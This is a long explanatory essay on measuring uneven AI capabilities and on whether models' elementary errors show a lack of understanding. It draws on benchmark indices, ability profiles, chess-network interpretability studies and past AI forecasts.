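On the AIME, people average 6.24 out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On the puzzles, people average 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini scored 41%, so its z-score is (41 − 64.2)/22.8 = −1.02. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | J |
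|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

By this measure, Gemini became stronger and more even, because it improved more at the puzzles than at mathematics. The average matters as well as J, because a model that is equally bad at everything has a J of 0.

It is hard to tell from the index alone whether 0.91 is a lot. Individual people are uneven too, and Morris and colleagues don't estimate a typical person's J. If people's scores on the two tests follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5, the gap between one person's two scores has a standard deviation of 1 and an average size of 0.8, so the average J is 0.40. About 7% of people would then be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, but only about one in 400 would be as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation is a guess, but some estimate like this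 is needed to tell a jagged model from one with ordinary strong and weak subjects.

### How much depends on the choices?

Morris and colleagues offer the Gemini figures as an illustration and leave serious measurement to later work. Two tasks are too few. The table shows how J changes if we add a hypothetical third task on which both models score the same.

| Score on the third task | J, Gemini 2.5 Pro | J, Gemini 3 Pro | Change |
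|---|---|---|---|
| No third task | 1.50 | 0.91 | −0.60 |
| +1 | 1.25 | 0.76 | −0.49 |
| −1 | 1.41 | 1.35 | −0.07 |
| −2 | 1.70 | 1.76 | +0.06 |

If both models score −1, the fall in J almost disappears, and if both score −2, the newer model is more jagged. Gemini 3 Pro improved on the original tasks, so a low score that didn't improve is now further below its other scores. Whether models are getting smoother can therefore depend on whether the list includes a task they are still bad at.

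The paper discusses three ways to choose the list. Psychologists' categories of mental ability are few enough to show on one chart, but they may leave out skills that people don't have. Practical skills such as coding and writing mean more to users, but there are too many of them. One US database lists 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. Tasks that people give to AI systems would be the most relevant to policymakers, but those tasks change as the systems improve.

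J also depends on which group of humans the models are compared with. The AIME figures come from contest entrants, who are far better at mathematics than most adults, while the puzzle figures don't come from experts. Suppose adults in general would average 1 out of 15 on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both models would be more than eight standard deviations above that average, and clipping would reduce both scores to +3. J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models would look much more jagged, and the newer model's progress in mathematics would no longer affect J.

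Without some limit on extreme scores, one vastly superhuman skill would determine the whole index. Morris and colleagues suggest tying the limit to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of people, which corresponds to a C of about 2.3 or 3.1. They also mention using the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that extreme values hardly affect. The Gemini scores are all below 2.3, so neither limit changes them. But when scores are clipped at a limit, a model whose strengths keep growing past it while its weaknesses catch up will appear to become smoother.

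The maximum possible score on each test also affects J. A perfect AIME score is 2.50 standard deviations above the entrants' average, and a perfect puzzle score is 1.57 above the human average. A model that got everything right on both tests would therefore have a J of 0.47, which is higher than the average person's J in the estimate above.

### Ten abilities

A profile, which scores each ability separately, shows unevenness that a single overall score can hide. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten abilities, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from a century of human test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

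| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained most in mathematics, reasoning and hearing, but did not improve in three of the ten abilities. It got no points for storing memories because it could not retain what it learned from one session to the next. The retrieval score includes four points for avoiding made-up facts, and GPT-5 got none of them.

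Whether GPT-5 is more or less uneven than GPT-4 in this table depends on which of two reasonable measures we use. The standard deviation of the ten scores rises from 2.7 to 3.1 points, so the gaps between abilities have grown, but as a share of the average score it falls from 99% to 55%. We can't use J to settle the question, because the scores aren't in human standard deviations.

The table also can't show superhuman strengths. A model that proves new theorems gets the same ten points for mathematics as one that handles school and early college topics well. The profile is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for finding the exceptional strengths that Morris and colleagues want regulators to watch.

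Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. A system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. Weighting the ten categories equally is also a choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes five broad domains from the same theory and puts all the sensory and motor abilities into one of them, so a weakness in hearing counts for less than it does when hearing is one of ten categories.

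Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding the scores up at all, because a sum lets strength in mathematics make up for a lack of memory. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M(p) = ( (1/n) × Σ sᵢ^p )^(1/p)

At p = 1 the generalized mean is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give more weight to the lowest scores. For scores of 90 and 10, it is 50 at p = 1, 30 as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean), and 18 at p = −1 (the harmonic mean). Fourati averages the results for all p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%, which makes little difference.

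This method handles scores of zero poorly, because the geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero. Fourati gets 16% for GPT-5 by replacing its zero for memory storage with one millionth of the human level. Replacing it with one thousandth, which is also close to zero, would double the 16%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles. This is weak support, because a percentage on a puzzle set and a percentage of human ability measure different things. He is still right that an average overstates how well a model can do a job that needs every ability at once.

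### Difficulty scales

A profile is more useful if it can predict which questions a model will get wrong. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in Nature in April 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues start by rating the questions on 18 scales they wrote, which run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how long the task would take a competent person and how unusual the task is, a property that McCoy and colleagues found to matter a lot.

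GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. The researchers then tested 15 language models and measured each ability separately, using only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one being measured. A model's ability is the level at which it answers half of these questions correctly. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, that level is 4.3 in natural science.

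This number has an advantage over a benchmark score because it doesn't depend on how many hard questions a test contains. Llama got 62% of the natural-science questions right. If a test repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands can also explain a failure. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is two levels too low. For actual predictions, the researchers trained a separate program for each model to estimate its chance of success from the question's 18 demands and how easy the question is to guess.

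They judged the predictions with a statistic called AUROC. It is the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The ADeLe Team, as Zhou's group calls itself after its set of rated questions, reports these figures:

| Model | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from unfamiliar tasks |
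|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.851 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.870 | 0.843 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.853 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.781 | 0.732 |

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, describes the result as about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is probably the AUROC of 0.882, which measures ranking, not the share of predictions that were correct.

On unfamiliar tasks, the method clearly beat programs that predicted success from the text of the question without using the scales. This is good evidence that much of the unevenness is systematic, because ratings based on human concepts would be of little use for predicting failures that were random or unrelated to anything people recognize as difficult. A fair number of surprises remain, though. For GPT-4o, the method ranks about 15% of pairs from unfamiliar tasks in the wrong order.

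The profiles also show that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, whereas reasoning models gain most in logic, abstraction and understanding other people. *Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses 16 of the scales to pick small sets of questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark and cost less to run.

The rated questions are text only, so the profiles don't measure performance on clocks or eye charts. Computing J from the profiles would also require testing people on the same scales to find the human average and standard deviation for each ability.

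### One general factor

Other research appears to contradict the idea of jagged capabilities. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a single number can summarize much of the difference between them. Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which a model of capability C is expected to score

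1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4o from November 2024 has an index value of 129, GPT-5 has 150, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has 161.

Researchers disagree about how many numbers are necessary. The ADeLe Team describes one 2023 study that found a single general factor behind the scores and another that found three. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found two. He called one general capability and the other "Claudiness", after Anthropic's models. The team attributes the disagreement to differences in the models and benchmarks in each study, and notes that Burnham's benchmarks mostly tested reasoning and mathematics.

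The team also argues that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that they are jagged. But the two beliefs are compatible, because a general factor describes how models differ from one another and jaggedness describes how each model differs from people. Three imaginary models illustrate this, with scores in human standard deviations.

| Model | Mathematics | Essays | Clocks | J |
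|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | −1 | −3 | 1.25 |
| Newer | +1 | 0 | −2 | 1.25 |
| Newest | +2 | +1 | −1 | 1.25 |

Scores on the three tasks have a correlation of 1 with each other, so a single number predicts every score perfectly. But each model is three standard deviations worse at clocks than at mathematics, and all the models are equally uneven.

As the ADeLe Team itself explains, this kind of analysis can't detect a weakness that all models share, because such a weakness doesn't distinguish one model from another. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories. That is one of the largest differences between these models and people, but it contributes nothing to a factor that explains why GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4.

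The strength of the general factor also depends on which models are in the sample. Among children aged 5 to 15, height and reading ability are strongly correlated, because older children are taller and read better. Among ten-year-olds, the correlation nearly disappears. Similarly, a sample that runs from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 will show strong correlations partly because newer models are better at most things.

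Models with similar index values can differ greatly on a single task. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are nearly tied on Epoch's index, at 155.6 and 155.1, but Gemini did far better on ClockBench. GPT-5.5 scores higher than both on the index, at 158.6, but plays much worse than Gemini on ChessBenchLLM.

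## Do elementary errors show that a system does not understand?

When a model recommends walking to the car wash, many people conclude that it doesn't really understand what a car wash is. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who understands car washes would not recommend walking there to wash a car.
2. The model recommends walking.
3. So the model does not understand car washes.

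If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. People make the same argument about clocks, arithmetic and chess.

The first premise is too strong, because people make elementary mistakes about things they understand. Vladimir Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move while he was world champion, even though he understood checkmate. A more careful premise is that people who understand a subject rarely make the error. On that premise, the error is evidence against understanding, but not proof.

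How strongly an error counts against understanding depends on how much more often it happens without understanding than with it. Suppose we are 90% sure that a person understands a subject, and that people make a certain error 2% of the time if they understand it and 60% of the time if they don't. By Bayes' rule, one error lowers our confidence to (0.9 × 0.02)/(0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6), or 23%. Now suppose a machine has trouble with the form of the question, so that it makes the error 30% of the time even if it understands. If the other figures stay the same, one error lowers our confidence only to 82%. Someone who reacts to a chatbot's mistake as they would to a colleague's is applying error rates learned from people.

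The second premise can also be wrong or incomplete. Whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the car wash question right depended on the instructions before it, so "the model recommends walking" is true only under some conditions. In some other cases the automatic grader was wrong, as when GenEval's grader rejected correct pictures.

Even if the argument is sound, it supports only a narrow conclusion. A model that misreads dials may not understand dials, but this doesn't show that it fails to understand mathematics.

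### Performance and competence

Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, linguists have distinguished competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do with that knowledge on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar.

Psychologists face the same problem with infants. Babies younger than about eight months usually don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't yet know that hidden objects still exist. Later experimenters measured where babies looked instead of what they reached for. Babies of about five months looked longer when a screen seemed to pass through a hidden box, which suggests that they expected the box to still be there. The interpretation remains disputed, but failing to reach for a toy clearly has possible causes other than ignorance.

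In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. He argued that a machine may fail a test because of limits unrelated to the ability being tested. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by putting the machine under human limits, putting people under the machine's limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. For example, some image classifiers change their answer when someone alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. People may resist such changes partly because their eyes don't register them, rather than because they understand the objects better.

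Language models show several such limits when they play chess. o4-mini lost many points against a random player because of the format of the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 made far more illegal moves when it had to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, a task most human players would also find hard without a board.

People can blame any failure on the format unless someone tests that explanation. If the format causes an error, a better format should remove it. Gemini 2.5 Pro read written boards almost perfectly and still did badly on chess puzzles, so the format doesn't explain its weak play. The slotted-spoon cases are harder to classify. The models often had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it, and many people would count using a fact where it matters as part of understanding it.

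### Right answers without understanding

Correct answers can be as misleading as errors about whether a system understands. The network that sorted skin lesions partly by whether the image contained a ruler gave correct answers for a bad reason. Researchers who study babies and animals spend years learning to design control experiments that rule out such explanations, as Mitchell points out in The Yale Review, but AI researchers have not generally adopted their methods.

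In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a given length. It would pass any written test of that length by looking up replies, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own. Chess has a real equivalent in the endgame tablebase, which stores the result of every position with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion in all. A program that consults it plays those endings perfectly without evaluating anything.

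Block's argument shows that correct behavior can't logically guarantee understanding. It doesn't show that any existing language model works by lookup, because a table covering every conversation would be impossibly large. Even chess has far too many positions for a complete table. A model that handles new cases must therefore compress what it has learned into something more general, though this could still be a collection of shortcuts.

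In 1980, John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those he receives. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand a word. Many critics reply that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook, and so contain the whole system, without learning what any symbol means.

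If Searle is right, a model's errors are irrelevant to whether it understands. A program that never recommended walking to a car wash would understand no more than one that always did. Anyone who treats elementary errors as evidence that a model doesn't understand assumes, against Searle, that correct behavior would have been evidence that it does.

### Better at writing than at choosing

Most people find it easier to recognize a good summary than to write one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that for AI models it is often the other way round. Let g be a score for producing answers to a task t, and u a score for understanding such answers. The hypothesis is that

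if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where ε is a margin large enough to matter. In other words, a person who writes as well as a model should understand the writing better than the model does.

The researchers first compared free answers with multiple choice. They used 13 language datasets, which covered conversation, reading, summaries and common sense, and hired crowd workers to judge the free answers and take the multiple-choice tests. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than people at producing answers but worse at choosing them, and on seven, both models did.

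When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it was correct 100% of the time if the other summaries were off topic, but 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. If there were five or fewer options, 19% is worse than guessing, so the model must have favored some of the wrong summaries over the right one. People's accuracy stayed high with both kinds of wrong summary.

The researchers also asked the models about texts the models had written. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends building a house. The story mentioned years of "sketching designs", but GPT-4 then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. Both models often answered such questions wrongly, and people who read the same texts did better.

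These comparisons have some weaknesses. The two tests aren't equally demanding, because many different summaries can count as good but only one multiple-choice option is correct. Comparing models with people partly corrects for this. The crowd workers also tended to prefer GPT-4's answers to human ones because GPT-4's were longer and more elegant. If style also influenced their judgments of correctness, the models' scores for producing answers are too high. For the questions about the models' own texts, the researchers assumed without testing that people could answer such questions about their own writing.

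The image results are even weaker evidence about whether a system understands what it makes, because Midjourney generated the pictures but separate models such as CLIP had to evaluate them.

### Good definitions, bad examples

A student who can define a haiku can usually recognize one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why exams rely on this connection and why it may not hold for language models.

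"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and calls the correct interpretation f*. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the possible ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions S can therefore be enough to test a person. The paper calls S a keystone set if the only human interpretation that agrees with f* on every question in S is f* itself.

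A language model might interpret a concept in a way that no person would, which gives correct answers to the exam questions but wrong answers to some other questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that the word didn't rhyme.

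To measure how common this is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could also identify examples of the concept, write a new example, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The table gives the share of wrong answers on these tasks for four of the models and for all seven together.

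| Model | Identifying examples | Writing an example | Editing an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

(The paper reports twice these figures for identifying examples, so that guessing would give 100%. The headline rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of answers were wrong.)

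The argument holds only if people who can define a concept can also use it, but no group of people took the same tests. The paper only gives examples of errors and asserts that a person who understood the concept would not make them. Teachers often meet students who can recite a definition but not apply it, so human error rates may be well above zero. People could also disagree about some of the labels, such as experts' opinions on which psychological biases appear in Reddit posts.

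The researchers anticipated part of this objection. In one test, they credited a model only if it had also classified several examples correctly, and then checked whether it could answer ten more questions about the concept. The stricter requirement improved the results only modestly. But ten correct answers is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

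Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models contradict themselves. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, and in a separate conversation had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in only about 2%. So self-contradiction can't explain why R1 failed half of the editing tasks.

A second, fully automatic test gave a very different result for o3-mini. The models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had already answered correctly, then graded the answers. They also had to write slightly incorrect answers and recognize them as wrong. o3-mini's grades differed from the expected ones in 33% of cases. The paper calls such figures a lower bound on misunderstanding, because each mismatch means that either the answer or the grade is wrong. But a single slip in working out how two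 cousins are related would also count, so the bound covers errors of every kind, including those that Firestone would attribute to performance.

The models in both papers date from early 2025 or before, so these error rates don't describe current systems. The closest evidence from 2026 is SaliTrap, where models also failed to apply facts they could state. Its questions were hand-picked, so its results can't show how often this happens.

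### A chessboard inside a language model

Researchers can also look inside a network. Chess suits this work because they always know the exact position and can compare it with what the network represents, as *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) pointed out.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on the written moves of 16 million Lichess games. The models were trained only to predict the next character and were never given a board or the rules. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against Stockfish's lowest level, rated about 1300. In a sample of 100 games, every game had diverged from all those in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying memorized games.

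Karvonen trained probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. At each point in a game, a layer of the network produces a list of 512 numbers. For each square, a probe computes 13 weighted sums of these numbers, one for an empty square and one for each type of piece in each color, and chooses the option with the highest sum. The best probes identified 99.6% of squares correctly in games that neither they nor the network had trained on. Probes on a network with random settings identified 74.7%, since many squares are easy to guess. If errors on different squares were independent, 99.6% accuracy per square would give a completely correct board about 77% of the time (0.996^64).

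A probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network used it, Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the numbers representing that piece from the network's internal activity. The written game stayed the same. If the network chose moves using its internal board, it should now play as though the piece were gone.

| Larger model | Moves legal on the real board | Moves legal with the piece removed |
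|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Piece deleted internally | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The change had the expected effect, so the network was using its internal board to choose moves. The change also made the network's representation of some other pieces less distinct.

Karvonen also found that the network estimated how good the players were, which would help it predict their moves because weak and strong players play differently. When games against Stockfish started with 20 random moves, the larger model won only 16.7% of them. After Karvonen added numbers associated with strong players to the model's internal activity, it won 43.2%. He suggests that the random opening made the game look like one between weak players, so the network predicted weak moves. If so, many of its bad moves came from predicting what a poor player would do rather than from an inability to play better.

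### Looking ahead within the network

A chess player has to anticipate replies as well as keep track of pieces. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero. With the engine's search switched off, the network had to choose each move in a single pass, and it still reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

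A network could play this well by recognizing patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, without considering future moves. The researchers tested whether Leela also looks ahead, using 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network didn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight move.

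Leela keeps a separate list of numbers for each square, so the researchers could replace the numbers for one square with those from a slightly different position. Replacing them for the square of the player's second move, such as h4, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in the tenth layer, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the few squares with an obvious role, even the most sensitive other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

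The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in it to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random settings.

There is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in these puzzles, but the researchers chose positions where looking ahead was especially useful and followed only one line of play. Diogo Cruz's *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though how far ahead it looks varies greatly between positions.

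AlphaZero seems to have learned ideas that even the best chess players can learn from. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguish the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that seemed absent from human games and that helped another AI system choose better moves. Four leading grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated these patterns, and afterwards they chose its preferred move more often. In one position, most players would continue on the kingside by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moved its queen as part of a plan to regroup its pieces on the queenside.

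The experiment included only four players, and they may have improved partly by practicing on positions of this kind. People can also learn from an endgame tablebase, which nobody thinks understands chess. The experiment is better evidence that AlphaZero's play follows general principles than that AlphaZero understands those principles as a grandmaster would.

### An impossible map of Manhattan

A model can predict well and still have a badly flawed representation of its subject. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. The models proposed a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Probes could read the taxi's current location from the models' internal activity.

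The researchers then reconstructed the street map that the models' directions implied. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Because of these flaws, the models' route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

A simplified version of Connect Four shows how nearly perfect predictions can hide a lack of understanding. Players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will almost always make a legal move, because columns are rarely full. If its moves were checked one at a time, the program would seem to know the game, even though it has no information about the position.

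Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. If two routes end at the same intersection, a model with a coherent map should allow the same onward routes after both. If they end at different intersections, at least one onward route is possible from only one of them, and the model should allow that route only from there. The taxi models did badly on these tests.

The models were trained only on directions, so the result doesn't show how coherently a general chatbot represents Manhattan. Still, it limits what we can conclude from Karvonen's probes. His network represents the board accurately and uses that representation, but neither its high rate of legal moves nor the probes' ability to read the squares guarantees that it treats a position the same way when different move orders lead to it.

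### Correct moves that the network discards

A probe can read information that a network's later layers never use, just as a bank may hold a customer's date of birth without considering it when deciding on a loan. A flexible probe may also work out the answer itself from simpler information. Researchers therefore compare their results with random networks and make changes inside the real one, as Karvonen and Jenner's team did. Tsiokos's small networks, described earlier, also did not make full use of what they had learned.

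A network may even use information and still act against it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this in the same Leela network by converting the activity after each of its 15 layers into a choice of move, as though the later layers had added nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but no longer did by the end. Some of these "forgotten puzzles" were checkmates in two moves.

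The researchers collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and repeated the look-ahead experiments on them. The network represented the later moves of the solution, and interfering with those representations made the correct first move less likely, though the effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. The network's separate estimate of the chance of winning was higher for the position after the correct move in 97% of cases.

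In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution the network discarded involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. The last layers also gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. Such caution is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

To test whether caution caused the errors, the researchers altered the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random changes of the same kind helped much less.

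The altered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. So the change did more than recover hidden solutions, perhaps because it made the network play more boldly, which chess puzzles reward. But the look-ahead experiments don't depend on this change, and they show that the network often worked out the correct line but chose another move.

This is a clear counterexample to the argument from error. Someone who saw only Leela's final choice would conclude that it had missed the checkmate, but it had found the right move and then discarded it. Sandmann and colleagues cite related findings in language models, where misleading examples or a tendency to agree with the user override correct answers that can be read from earlier layers. Nobody has shown that the car wash error arises this way.

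### What would settle the disagreement?

Ilya Sutskever argued in 2023 that predicting text well requires understanding what the text describes. In an interview quoted in The Yale Review, he said that a network that learns to do this is "learning a world model", including people's hopes and motivations. Karvonen's network supports a modest version of this claim, because it learned to represent a board it was never shown by learning to predict written moves. This result is also compatible with Sutskever's later complaint that models generalize poorly, if they learn real but incomplete pictures of the world.

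Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he expected AI systems to become much more intelligent than people. Today's elementary errors don't refute that prediction, because it is about the future.

Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Learning to play legal chess from text isn't a counterexample, because a few dozen symbols can completely describe a chess position but not a kitchen. Many current models also learn from images and from using software, so their failures and successes no longer test a claim about language alone.

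Mitchell emphasizes that people have bodies, explore the world actively and care about the consequences of their actions. She takes models' strange and inconsistent errors as evidence that any world models they have "are not like ours". This conclusion is easier to defend than the claim that the models understand nothing, because a system could represent a subject differently from people and still answer new questions about it reliably.

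Another view is that understanding comes in degrees and varies by subject. The philosopher Alison Hills has argued that understanding why something is true involves several abilities, such as explaining it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. A model that can define a rhyme scheme but can't write lines that follow it has some of these abilities and lacks others. On this view, "Does it understand?" is a poor question unless the asker specifies the subject and the ability. The view could fit any result unless its supporters say in advance which abilities matter and how reliable they must be.

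Several observations would help to choose between real understanding of a subject and a collection of shortcuts.

| Change | Expected if the system understands | Expected if it relies on shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a difficulty with input or format | The error mostly disappears | The error often remains |
| Keep the rule but make the case unfamiliar | Accuracy changes little | Accuracy drops sharply |
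| Reach the same situation by another route | The answers stay the same | The answers differ |
| Edit one fact inside the network | Related answers change together | Only some of them change |

Existing results are mixed. AlphaZero's failure on unfamiliar fortresses and GPT-4's trouble with a shift of 12 look like reliance on familiar cases. Karvonen's results with edited boards fit the left-hand prediction in the last row fairly well. No row would persuade someone who agrees with Searle, because he thinks no program could understand, however it behaved.

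To test LeCun's claim, researchers would need a different experiment. They would train otherwise similar models with and without images or physical interaction and compare them on unfamiliar everyday problems. If the text-only model still performed as well as the other as both grew, that would be strong evidence against his claim. The potemkin tests would be much easier to improve. Researchers could give the same questions to current models and to people who had just defined the concepts correctly, which would replace the argument's assumed human error rate with a measured one.

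## How well did earlier successes and failures predict what came next?

Since the 1950s, people have predicted the future of AI from what it could and couldn't yet do, and enough time has passed to check many of their predictions. Forecasters who took an impressive program as a sign that much more would soon follow have a poor record, and so do those who took a failure as a sign of a lasting limit.

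### A chess champion by 1967

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture, written with Allen Newell, predicting that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. Simon and Newell also predicted that, within the same period, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints much of the text, which appeared in a journal in 1958.

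The forecast of a computer chess champion took 40 years to come true, if Deep Blue's win over Kasparov counts. The forecast about a theorem took about as long. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. The music forecast is too vague to assign a date to its fulfillment, and most psychological theories still aren't written as programs.

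Simon and Newell were extrapolating from programs that worked. Their Logic Theorist, written with J. C. Shaw, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic, and other machines designed electric motors and played decent checkers. The evidence for chess was weaker. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reports that a ten-year-old novice beat Simon and Newell's chess program in 35 moves in 1960.

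Newell, Shaw and Simon also expected that building a chess champion would teach us something about thinking in general. They wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They had in mind a program that considered a few promising moves, as a grandmaster does, which might well have been useful for other problems. Simon admitted in 1996 that he hadn't foreseen how much brute force would contribute, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. The forecast was wrong about the method as well as the date, and the error about the method matters more because the machine that finally won could only play chess.

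### Hofstadter changes his mind

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would be generally intelligent and as moody as a person. If asked to play, it might reply, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

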